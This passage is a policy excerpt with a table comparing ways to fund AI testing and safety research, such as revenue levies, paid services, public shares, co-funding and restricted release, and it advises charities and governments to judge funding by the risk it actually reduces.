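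| Compulsory levy on revenue | Perhaps $105 million a year from two AI companies | None | Moderate | Slight decrease |
| Paid service | A few million dollars a year for Wikimedia | None | Low | Little |
| Public shares | Nothing until the government sells them or receives dividends | None | Low | Increase if they finance more computing |
| Co-funding | £5.6 million from OpenAI | None | Low | Depends on the research |
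| Restricted release | None | Most outside researchers | High | Decrease if the secret holds |

A charity funding an ordinary testing tool should usually release it without conditions and let the maintainers sell support. It can also invite developers to contribute to a common research pool, as long as it would still pay for the most important work if they refused. A government can also impose a levy on revenue, but should judge the levy by what the money buys. If it spent the $105 million on research that developers would have done anyway, it would reduce very little risk despite having recovered a good deal of money.
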